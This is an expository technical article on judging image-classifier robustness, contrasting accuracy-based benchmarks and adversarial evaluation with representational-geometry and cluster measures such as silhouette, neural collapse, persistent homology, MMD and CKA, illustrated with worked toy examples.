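# Representational Geometry and Cluster Structure as Measures of Neural Network Robustness

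## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct despite noise in the picture, a deliberate attack, a new source of data, or an alteration to the network itself. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing the network's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, before and after such a change. Some also examine the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, which can be treated as coordinates that give each picture a point in space. The distances and angles between these points make up the network's representational geometry, and the way the points group is its cluster structure. Pictures of the same class usually lie close together, and a change may make these groups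 less distinct even when the answers stay the same.

### One image through a classifier

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks small enough to follow step by step. The networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image enters as 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer computes 128 different weighted sums of these numbers and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer does the same with the 128 results to produce 64 numbers. Replacing negatives with zero makes the first layer non-linear. Without a non-linear step between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

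The numbers that a layer puts out are its activations. For one input they form a vector, which is the layer's representation of that input. The layer with 64 units is the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the answer. Only the readout follows it, a linear layer that turns the 64 numbers into ten class scores, or logits:

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $h(x)$ is the penultimate representation of image $x$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned weights and offset for class $k$. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability is the network's confidence.

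Larger networks have more layers of more elaborate kinds, but they usually end the same way. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, describe deep classifiers as a feature extractor, which computes $h(x)$, followed by a linear head. Because the head is linear, the points where two classes tie form a flat surface in the penultimate space, and the decision boundaries lie on these surfaces. In the digit network, the boundaries divide the 64-dimensional space into ten regions, one per digit, and the network's answer depends only on which region contains $h(x)$.

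### From a probe set to a cloud of points

A single representation is hard to interpret, so researchers choose a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, and record the representation of each one at the same layer. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a visualisation method for trained networks, does this with hooks, small functions that copy out a layer's activations without altering the network. One of its probe sets contains 200 test images, twenty per class, from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With $N$ inputs and $d$ units in the layer, the result is a table of $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and together the rows form a cloud of points. Ismalej and colleagues use 1,000 test images and 64 units, which gives 1,000 points in 64 dimensions.

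We can ask three things about such a cloud. One is its geometry, which consists of distances and angles. Measuring geometry involves choosing between the two, because doubling every activation doubles the straight-line distances but leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. Athreya and Rosen use angles by default, on the view that a representation's direction carries more of its meaning than its length does.

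Cluster structure describes which points group together, and it can stay the same when the geometry changes a lot. For example, two well-separated clusters remain two clusters if the gap between them doubles. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) suggests that which points are neighbours may matter more to what a network can compute than whether other points are "far" or "very far" apart.

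Topology concerns connectedness and holes. These can be measured by drawing a line between every two points closer than some threshold, then counting the separate pieces and the loops. A closed ring of points and a ring with a small gap have almost the same pairwise distances, but only the closed ring has a loop. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates this with hypothetical shapes that differ only in whether they touch themselves, a difference that barely changes a table of pairwise distances. Cluster structure and topology overlap in counting separate pieces. Athreya and Rosen consider only that part of topology, because a loop describes the shape of one class's cloud of points and does not show whether that class is separate from the others.

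### Standard robustness tests

The ordinary robustness tests of 2025 and 2026 don't require any analysis of representational geometry or cluster structure. They first measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network answers correctly, and then robust accuracy, the share it still answers correctly after a specified corruption or attack.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen corruptions at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10. The paper's main metric, mean corruption error, adds up a network's errors over the five severities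 of each corruption, divides by the total for AlexNet (an influential network from 2012) on the same images, and averages these ratios, as percentages, over the fifteen corruptions. AlexNet therefore scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, but its error on clean images was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error first, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall.

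*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, averages accuracy over all corruption types and severities. Other papers report accuracy only at the highest severity, including *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) for CIFAR-10-C and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) for ImageNet-C. Two figures for the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

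A more serious problem affects models trained on images from across the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that this training data already contains plenty of blur, noise and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with these distortions. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Among nine models with web-scale training, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on older benchmarks.

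**Adversarial attacks.** An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. The budget limits the size of the change. The most common budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, lets the attacker alter every colour value, but none by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another common budget, 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255.

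Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if no change within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Computing that exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where it fails, and the bound can be far above the true value. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. Two repeatedly nudge the image in the direction that most increases a measure of error, adjusting the step size as they go. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the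 original paper had reported, and for thirteen models the drop was more than 10%.

AutoAttack remains the usual test of adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes this to AutoAttack's fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed against a specific defence.

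In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) writes that the standard report on a new defence gives two numbers, clean accuracy and accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that survey at the 8/255 budget scores 93.6% and 75.28%, and all 98 models at that budget average 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images, a comparison that Bunzel complains is almost always missing.

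**Shifted test sets.** Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with a photograph of a king penguin from ImageNet and a cartoon of one from ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 unmodified photographs that are hard for standard models to classify. ImageNet-V2 probably has the mildest shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes it as new photographs from the same 1,000 classes, gathered by a similar protocol.

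The result is an accuracy on the shifted set, or sometimes a ratio. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy to get the fraction of a model's accuracy that remains under the shift. A model that falls from 90% to 45% has the same ratio, one half, as one that falls from 60% to 30%, so readers also need at least one of the two accuracies to tell such models apart.

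### Why accuracy is coarse

All these tests end in a count of right answers, and an answer depends only on the side of a decision boundary on which a point falls. The distance to the boundary is a separate quantity. In the penultimate layer it is easy to compute. If class $i$ has the highest score, the straight-line distance from $h(x)$ to the surface where it ties with class $j$ is

$$\frac{s_i(x) - s_j(x)}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

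Suppose noise moves an image closer to the decision boundary, from a distance of 5 to 0.1. The model still classifies the image correctly, so accuracy is unchanged, but a little more noise of the same kind could now cause an error.

The readout processes each image separately, so accuracy doesn't depend on where the other points lie. A class could split into two clusters inside its region, or move right up to the boundary with another class, without lowering accuracy.

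Averaging over a test set also hides changes that cancel out. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the clean and altered versions of each image. The drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. If 100 images in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 90 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 190 answers have changed. Accuracy also doesn't register cases where the answer stays right but the network's confidence falls below the level at which a user would accept it.

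Direct measurements suggest that accuracy leaves out substantial information. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that all the networks they studied classified correctly, so the networks had identical accuracy on those images. They then searched for the nearest boundary around each image, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The boundary stayed close in many of them. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, pushed the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

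Those distances are between images in pixel space. They show that equally accurate networks can have unequal safety margins, but not that their internal representations differ in any useful way. To examine the representations, Ismalej and colleagues measure how far an attack moves each point in the penultimate layer, whether the cloud of points as a whole has changed, and whether an attacked image still has its clean original among its ten nearest neighbours.

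### Three questions

Because the readout's boundaries are flat, accuracy can in principle hold while internal structure degrades. Only experiments can show whether trained networks behave this way under realistic noise, attack, compression or retraining.

If a network's internal structure does rearrange, the change matters to a user only when it comes with errors, either now or under conditions that nobody has tested yet. Without such errors, a falling structural score has no bearing on the network's robustness.

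Structural measures also need to be compared with simpler tests to see which better predict poor robustness. Structural measures require access to the activations, and many also require a labelled probe set, whereas several alternatives need only the network's outputs. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box, add random noise of growing strength and plot how fast the error rises. Ngnawé and colleagues use the gap between the two highest class scores, which is available from every prediction. In all but two of the adversarially trained models they examined, this gap ranked images in much the same order as their distance from the boundary in pixel space, with a rank correlation as high as 0.86.

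Confidence alone is a fairly strong baseline for predicting failures. Wei and colleagues studied which correctly classified images would be misclassified after being re-photographed from a screen or a print. Averaged over 44 classifiers and under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest confidence contained 58% of the screen failures and 36% of the print failures, compared with about 20% for a random fifth of the images. Ranking images by the average probability of the right class under synthetic corruptions, which also uses only the classifiers' outputs, raised the figures to 67% and 45%.

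## How the structure of representations is measured

Researchers describe how closely a class's representations cluster by computing measures over many representations at once. Some measures describe a single cloud of points, such as the representations of a clean probe set. Others compare two clouds, such as the representations of the same images before and after an attack. Some require a class label for every point, while others use only the positions.

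Six points on a line are enough to work out most of the measures by hand. Suppose the penultimate layer has a single unit, so each representation is one number, and the decision boundary is at 0. Three images of class A lie at -5, -4 and -3, and three images of class B at 3, 4 and 5. A disturbance, such as image noise, then moves the A points to -9, -1 and -0.5 and the B points to 0.5, 1 and 9, in the same order. Every A point is still negative and every B point is still positive, so accuracy stays at 100%. But four of the six points are now within 1 of the boundary, while the closest points were previously 3 away.

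### Spread within one cloud

**Silhouette.** The silhouette of a point compares its distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the mean distance from point $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A silhouette near 1 means that the point sits well inside its own cluster, and a negative one means that it is closer, on average, to another cluster. If we treat the two classes as the clusters, the A points score as follows:

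| Point | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| -5 (before) | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 |
| -4 (before) | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| -3 (before) | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |
| -9 (after) | 8.25 | 12.5 | 0.34 |
| -1 (after) | 4.25 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| -0.5 (after) | 4.5 | 4 | -0.11 |

Class B is the mirror image of class A, so the mean over all six points falls from about 0.83 to 0.09.

Analysts without labels can compute the silhouette on clusters that an algorithm has found. Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026), in *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, did this with k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly adjusting the groups' centres. Because k-means returns groups even when the points form a continuum, the researchers reran it from ten random starts. They advise against treating the silhouette as evidence of real groups when the runs disagree.

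The mean silhouette can also stay the same when the grouping of points changes almost entirely. Horsley and colleagues clustered sonar images of a coral reef, with many patches of seabed recorded on more than one pass. The mean silhouette was about 0.23 whichever image of each patch they used, but the clusters from one set of images hardly matched those from another. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.08. The silhouette can also score long or curved clusters poorly, even when a clear gap separates them, because it uses mean distances.

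**Within-class and between-class variance.** Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, of each class's representations to shrink towards a single point. Its usual measure, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means, and so requires labels. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) gives the formula for $K$ classes of $n$ points each:

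$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_{k,i}-\bar h_k)(h_{k,i}-\bar h_k)^\top$$

$$\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar h_k-\bar h_G)(\bar h_k-\bar h_G)^\top$$

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The vector $h_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th representation in class $k$, $\bar h_k$ is the mean of that class, and $\bar h_G$ is the mean of all points. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which works like division but skips directions in which the class means do not differ. The pseudo-inverse is needed because ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so ordinary division would be impossible in a layer of 64 units.

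On the line, each matrix is a single number. The variance within classes rises from 0.67 to 15.17, and the variance between class means falls from 16 to 12.25. NC1 therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.62.

Because of the pseudo-inverse, scatter in the skipped directions adds nothing to NC1, however large it is. NC1 also uses only means and variances, so it can give the same value for a class that is spread evenly and a class that has split into two tight pieces. And since it is a ratio, it can fall while every class spreads out, if the class means move apart faster. This may partly explain a result in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), where a topological measure of variability within classes rose as NC1 fell during training. In a late layer, that measure finished at 14 to 242 times its initial value, depending on the dataset.

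An NC1 value also depends on which images are used to compute it. *Topological Neural Collapse* evaluates it on the training set, whereas *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) takes the class means from whichever dataset is being studied.

A related measure in *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, is the share of points that lie closer to another class's mean than to their own. In the example, the class means move only from -4 and 4 to -3.5 and 3.5, so this share is zero before and after the disturbance and, like accuracy, does not reflect the change.

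**Participation ratio.** The participation ratio estimates how many directions a cloud spreads in. It requires no labels. The analyst computes the covariance matrix of the cloud and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is $m$ when the variance is equal in $m$ directions and zero in the others. If one direction has nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1. The effective rank that Horsley and colleagues report is a similar count based on entropy.

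The participation ratio does not show whether points form clusters. It is 9 for ten classes that have each collapsed to a point, with all ten points equally far apart, and it is also 9 for a round ball of points in nine dimensions with no clusters. For points on a line the ratio is always 1, so it cannot detect a disturbance that keeps them on the line.

### Clusters at a chosen distance

Another approach clusters the points without using their labels. The analyst joins every pair of points at distance $t$ or less, treats each connected piece as a cluster, and then compares the clusters with the classes. Two distant points can end up in the same cluster if a chain of short links connects them.

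Athreya and Rosen compare clusters with classes through two scores, purity and homogeneity:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{j}|C_k \cap T_j| \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\max_{k}|T_j \cap C_k|$$

The sets $C_k$ are the clusters and the sets $T_j$ are the classes. Purity is the share of points whose class is the majority class of their cluster, so it falls when clusters mix classes. Homogeneity is the share of points that lie in the largest single-cluster piece of their class, and it falls when a class breaks up. (Elsewhere the word often refers to an entropy-based score that behaves more like purity.)

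With $t = 2$, the original six points form two clusters that match the classes, and both scores are 1. After the disturbance, the points form three clusters: -9 alone, 9 alone, and the four points in the middle. The middle cluster contains two points from each class, so only two of its four count towards purity. Purity is (1 + 2 + 1)/6, or 0.67. The largest piece of each class has two points, so homogeneity is (2 + 2)/6, also 0.67.

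Other thresholds give different scores for the same disturbed points:

| Threshold $t$ | Clusters | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | six single points | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | {-9}, {-1, -0.5}, {0.5, 1}, {9} | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 to just under 8 | {-9}, {-1, -0.5, 0.5, 1}, {9} | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 or more | one cluster of six | 0.5 | 1 |

The top row shows why purity alone is misleading. If every point is its own cluster, purity is 1 even with random labels, because the majority class of each cluster is the class of its only member. Homogeneity has the opposite weakness, since it is 1 whenever all the points form one cluster. Raising the threshold merges clusters, which Athreya and Rosen prove can never raise purity or lower homogeneity.

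Purity alone can also be misleading in practice, making the first layer of a network appear better organised than the last. Athreya and Rosen measured 200 CIFAR-10 images in each layer of a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the first layer, the images formed 199 clusters, with a purity of 1.00 and a homogeneity of 0.05, the lowest value possible for ten classes and 200 points. In the last layer, they formed 33 clusters, with a purity of 0.96 and a homogeneity of 0.87.

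### Persistent homology

Persistent homology avoids the choice of a single threshold by recording what happens at all of them. It uses only the distances between points, without labels. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, survey its uses on neural networks. The most common version, the Vietoris–Rips filtration, works like this:

1. Compute the distance between every two points.
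2. Start with a threshold $t$ of 0, where every point is a separate component.
3. Raise $t$. When it reaches the distance between two points, draw an edge between them. When three points have edges between every pair, fill in the triangle, and do the same with larger groups in higher dimensions.
4. Note the value of $t$ at which each component, loop or void appears (its birth) and the value at which it vanishes (its death). A component dies when it merges with another, and a loop dies when filled triangles cover it.
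5. Draw each feature as a bar from birth to death. The set of bars is the barcode. The same information plotted as points, with birth on one axis and death on the other, is the persistence diagram.

Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate components. At $t = 1$ the sides appear, which merges the components into one and encloses a loop. At $t = \sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, the diagonals appear and filled triangles cover the square. The barcode has three component bars from 0 to 1, a fourth component bar that never ends, and a loop bar from 1 to 1.41. Analysts usually interpret long bars as structure and short ones as noise.

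The zero-dimensional part of the barcode, written $H_0$, covers only the components. For $N$ points it always has $N - 1$ finite bars, and their lengths are the distances at which components merge. In the six-point example these merge distances are:

- before the disturbance: 1, 1, 1, 1, 6
- after the disturbance: 0.5, 0.5, 1, 8, 8

Before the disturbance, the two classes merge last, at a distance of 6. Afterwards they merge at a distance of 1, through the points at -0.5 and 0.5, and the two long bars come from the stray points at -9 and 9. The points now form three well-separated clusters, as the barcode indicates, but these clusters aren't the classes, and the barcode can't show this without labels. Total persistence, the summed length of the finite bars, rises from 10 to 18 even though the classes become harder to separate.

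Ballester and colleagues describe the bottleneck distance, which compares two persistence diagrams by pairing their bars so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible. A bar may also be left unpaired, which counts as a mismatch of half its length. In the example, the bottleneck distance is 4 because only one of the two bars of length 8 can pair with the old bar of length 6, and leaving the other unpaired counts as a mismatch of 4. The related Wasserstein distances raise each mismatch to a chosen power and add up the results, instead of taking the largest mismatch.

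Single-linkage clustering, a much older method, produces exactly the same merges as $H_0$. It starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other.

This follows from sorting all pairs of points by distance and adding the edges between them one at a time, shortest first. An edge within a component leaves the number of components unchanged. An edge between two components merges them, and one bar ends at that edge's length. All shorter edges have already been added, so no two points in separate components are closer together than the ends of the new edge. Single linkage would therefore merge the same two components next, at the same distance. The same argument applies to every later merge. Filled triangles don't affect the components, because their corners are already connected. If several edges have the same length,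 the order of merges may vary, but the list of merge distances does not.

Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that $H_0$ is equivalent to single-linkage clustering. They say the value of their method lies in its use of the whole range of scales, its choice of distances and its labelled displays. Because of the equivalence, $H_0$ contains no more information about whether classes separate than a single-linkage tree does. Persistent homology adds new information only through loops and voids.

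Single linkage is also sensitive to stray points. Adding one point at 0 to the original six reduces the largest merge distance from 6 to 3, even though none of the six has moved.

### Comparing two clouds within one network

When only the inputs change and the network stays the same, the representations before and after the change share a coordinate system, so each can be compared directly with its original. Ismalej and colleagues use three measures that make this comparison without labels.

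**Normalized displacement** is the average distance that points move, divided by the typical distance between clean points:

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{adv}}\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{i \neq j}\lVert h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_j^{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

The six points move by 3.17 on average. Dividing this by the median distance between clean points, which is 7, gives 0.45. Displacement doesn't depend on direction, so a move of 3 towards the boundary counts the same as a move of 3 away from it.

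**Nearest-neighbour recovery** is the share of disturbed points whose own original is among their $k$ nearest clean points:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,i \in \mathcal{N}_k(h_i^{\text{adv}})\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_k(h_i^{\text{adv}})$ contains the $k$ clean points nearest to the disturbed point, and the bracket equals 1 if the original is one of them. With $k = 1$, four of the six points recover their originals. The point that moved from -4 to -1 doesn't, because it is now closer to the clean point at -3. Its mirror image in class B fails for the same reason. With $k = 2$, all six recover theirs, so recovery can be perfect even when the silhouette is close to zero.

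**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, measures how far the two clouds differ as distributions. It scores the similarity of two points with a Gaussian kernel, $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. It then adds the average similarity within each cloud and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. For clean points $x_i$ and disturbed points $y_i$:

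$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Ismalej and colleagues pool the clean and disturbed points and set $\gamma$ to one over the squared median distance between them. To judge whether an MMD value is large, they shuffle the clean and disturbed labels 1,000 times and recompute the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. It can be close to 1 because each disturbed point usually lies near its original, which makes the two sets more alike than a random split would.

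MMD does not use the pairing between original and disturbed points. If a disturbance flips the sign of all six original points, A and B exchange places and every answer becomes wrong. The MMD is still exactly zero, because the set of occupied positions is unchanged. Normalized displacement does detect the exchange, with a value of 8/7, or about 1.14.

### Comparing clouds from different networks

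Separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. The twelfth unit in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth unit in another, and the two layers being compared may not have the same number of units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty measures for comparing representations. The three measures described below require the same inputs, in the same order, in both networks, but they do not require labels.

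A **representational dissimilarity matrix** stores the distances between representations instead of their coordinates. For $N$ inputs, it is an $N \times N$ matrix whose entry $D_{ij} = d(h_i, h_j)$ is the distance between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. To compare networks, an analyst computes one matrix for each and correlates the matrices' entries, counting each pair of inputs once. Neuroscientists introduced this procedure as representational similarity analysis. For the six points, the Pearson correlation between the fifteen distances before the disturbance and the fifteen after it is 0.36.

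With ten equally large classes, about 90% of all pairs join points from different classes. Changes within a class affect a small share of the entries, so the correlation can be high even when points within classes are substantially rearranged.

**Centered kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares tables of similarities. In the linear version, the analyst subtracts the mean from each unit's activations and fills a matrix $S$ with the dot products between all pairs of points. A second matrix $S'$ does the same for the other network. Then

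$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(S',S')}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(S,S') = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S H_N S' H_N)}{(N-1)^2}$$

where $H_N$ is a matrix that subtracts row or column means. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

When the points lie on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. In the example this is $101^2/(100 \times 164.5)$, or 0.62. The two outermost points contribute 90 of the 101, and the four points that now lie close to the boundary contribute the other 11. Points far from the centre therefore influence CKA most, even though the others are more at risk of misclassification. CKA can also be too high when there are fewer inputs than units, and Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimator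 for that case.

**Procrustes distance** is what remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(R,R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert RQ - R'\rVert_F$$

The rows of $R$ and $R'$ are the representations, $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. On a line, $Q$ can only flip the points or leave them alone. Leaving them alone gives the smaller distance here, $\sqrt{62.5}$, or about 7.9. Analysts often centre both sets of points and scale them to the same overall size before computing the distance.

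None of these three measures changes if one of the clouds rotates, provided the dissimilarity matrices use Euclidean distances. This is reasonable when comparing two separately trained networks, because each has its own readout, which can rotate along with the representations it receives. It is a serious limitation when studying one network under attack, because the readout stays fixed. If all six original points flip sign, the matrices correlate perfectly, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, yet every answer is wrong. Klabunde and colleagues recommend first deciding which transformations leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand, then choosing a measure that is unaffected by exactly those transformations.

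### Choices that change the result

The choice of layer can affect the result more than the choice of measure. In Athreya and Rosen's vision transformer, homogeneity was 0.23 three layers from the end, 0.77 in the next layer and 0.87 in the last. A finding about a network's clusters may therefore hold for only one or two of its layers.

Some analysts also compress the points before measuring them. Ismalej and colleagues report most of their results in three dimensions, after applying M-PHATE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data that is designed to preserve both local and global structure. In one case, they trained and tested networks on the same attack with a budget of 16/255. Every attacked image had its clean original among its ten nearest neighbours in the original 64 dimensions, but only 84% did in three dimensions, so the compression caused at least some of the apparent damage.

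**Distance.** The choice between straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, can determine whether a change is detected. On the line, the cosine distance is 0 between points on the same side of zero and 2 between points on opposite sides. The mean silhouette is therefore 1 both before and after the disturbance, and the merge distances stay at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. A line is an extreme case because it has only two directions, but in any number of dimensions, cosine distance misses changes that affect only a vector's length. It also depends on where the origin is, so subtracting the mean from every point changes the angles but not the straight-line distances. However, straight-line distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to become nearly equal, which is another reason Athreya and Rosen use angles by default.

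**Scale.** An analyst can use the same threshold for both clouds or choose the best one for each. Athreya and Rosen choose the threshold that maximises $0.7P + 0.3H$. For the six disturbed points, this rule selects $t = 0.5$, where purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.67. The classes then seem to have broken up without mixing, whereas at the fixed threshold of 2 they also mix. Because the rule weights purity so heavily, with ten classes and 200 points it can always reach a score of 0.715 by putting each point in its own cluster, however poor the representation is. High purity after a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that the classes have stayed apart, unless the threshold was fixed in advance.

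**Sample size.** Athreya and Rosen also varied the size of the probe set. The last layer had 23 components with 250 images and 464 with 2,000, although accuracy was about 96% in both cases. Component counts are therefore comparable only between probe sets of the same size. Even then they vary. Ten different sets of 200 images gave between 18 and 52 components, or 9 to 10 when very small ones were removed. Analysis time also increased with set size, from about twelve seconds for all twelve layers with 250 images to roughly forty minutes with 2,000.

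The balance between classes in the probe set also affects the measurement. When Athreya and Rosen drew uneven probe sets, classes with at least 15 images had on average more than 90% of those images in a single cluster, compared with around 80% for classes with five or fewer. The network was the same throughout, so a rare class can look fragmented because the probe set contains too few examples of it.

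**Normalization.** Dividing by a typical distance makes networks with different activation sizes comparable, but that distance also varies between networks. Among the digit networks of Ismalej and colleagues, two groups trained on different attacks had median clean distances of 23.1 and 29.7. After division, the same raw movement would be 29% larger in the first group.

Normalization can also hide a change that matters. Suppose a disturbance halves every coordinate in the original example, moving the points to -2.5, -2, -1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The silhouette and NC1 do not change, and CKA between the two clouds is 1, because none of these measures depends on overall size. But every point is now half as far from the boundary, so a later shift of 2 would push some points across it, although the same shift would not have pushed any of the original points across.

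## What can be proved about outputs and internal structure

A network's outputs do not determine its internal geometry. To see why, take any trained classifier with representation $h(x)$, readout weights $W$ and offsets $b$, and choose any invertible matrix $A$. Replace the representation with $Ah(x)$ and the readout weights with $WA^{-1}$. The class scores become

$$WA^{-1}\,A\,h(x) + b = W h(x) + b,$$

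which is what they were before, for every possible input. If $A$ is a rotation, the distances between representations also stay the same. Most matrices stretch some directions more than others, though, and then the distances and clusters can change greatly.

### A tenfold stretch

Suppose the penultimate layer has two units and the readout gives the second a weight of zero. Two images of class A have the representations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and two images of class B have (3, 0) and (3, 1). The network answers B when the first coordinate is above 2. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten moves the points to (1, 0), (1, 10), (3, 0) and (3, 10). Dividing the second unit's readout weight by ten to compensate leaves it at zero, so the readout does not change.

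| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from each point to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Mean silhouette | 0.53 | -0.39 |
| Single-linkage merge distances | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 10 |
| NC1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the stretch, a threshold of 1 recovers the two classes exactly. Afterwards, the first merges join a point from class A to a point from class B, so no threshold recovers the classes. CKA, which compares the pairwise similarities within two point clouds, is only 0.28 between the original and stretched versions. NC1 stays at 0 because its calculation excludes the stretched direction.

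An ordinary network can contain this stretch. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and offset by ten multiplies its activation by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten keeps the network's output the same.

The two versions classify every image identically, including noisy and attacked ones, so they have the same robust accuracy under any change to the input, even though one has well-separated classes and the other has a negative silhouette. The geometry of one layer therefore cannot determine how robust a network is to input changes.

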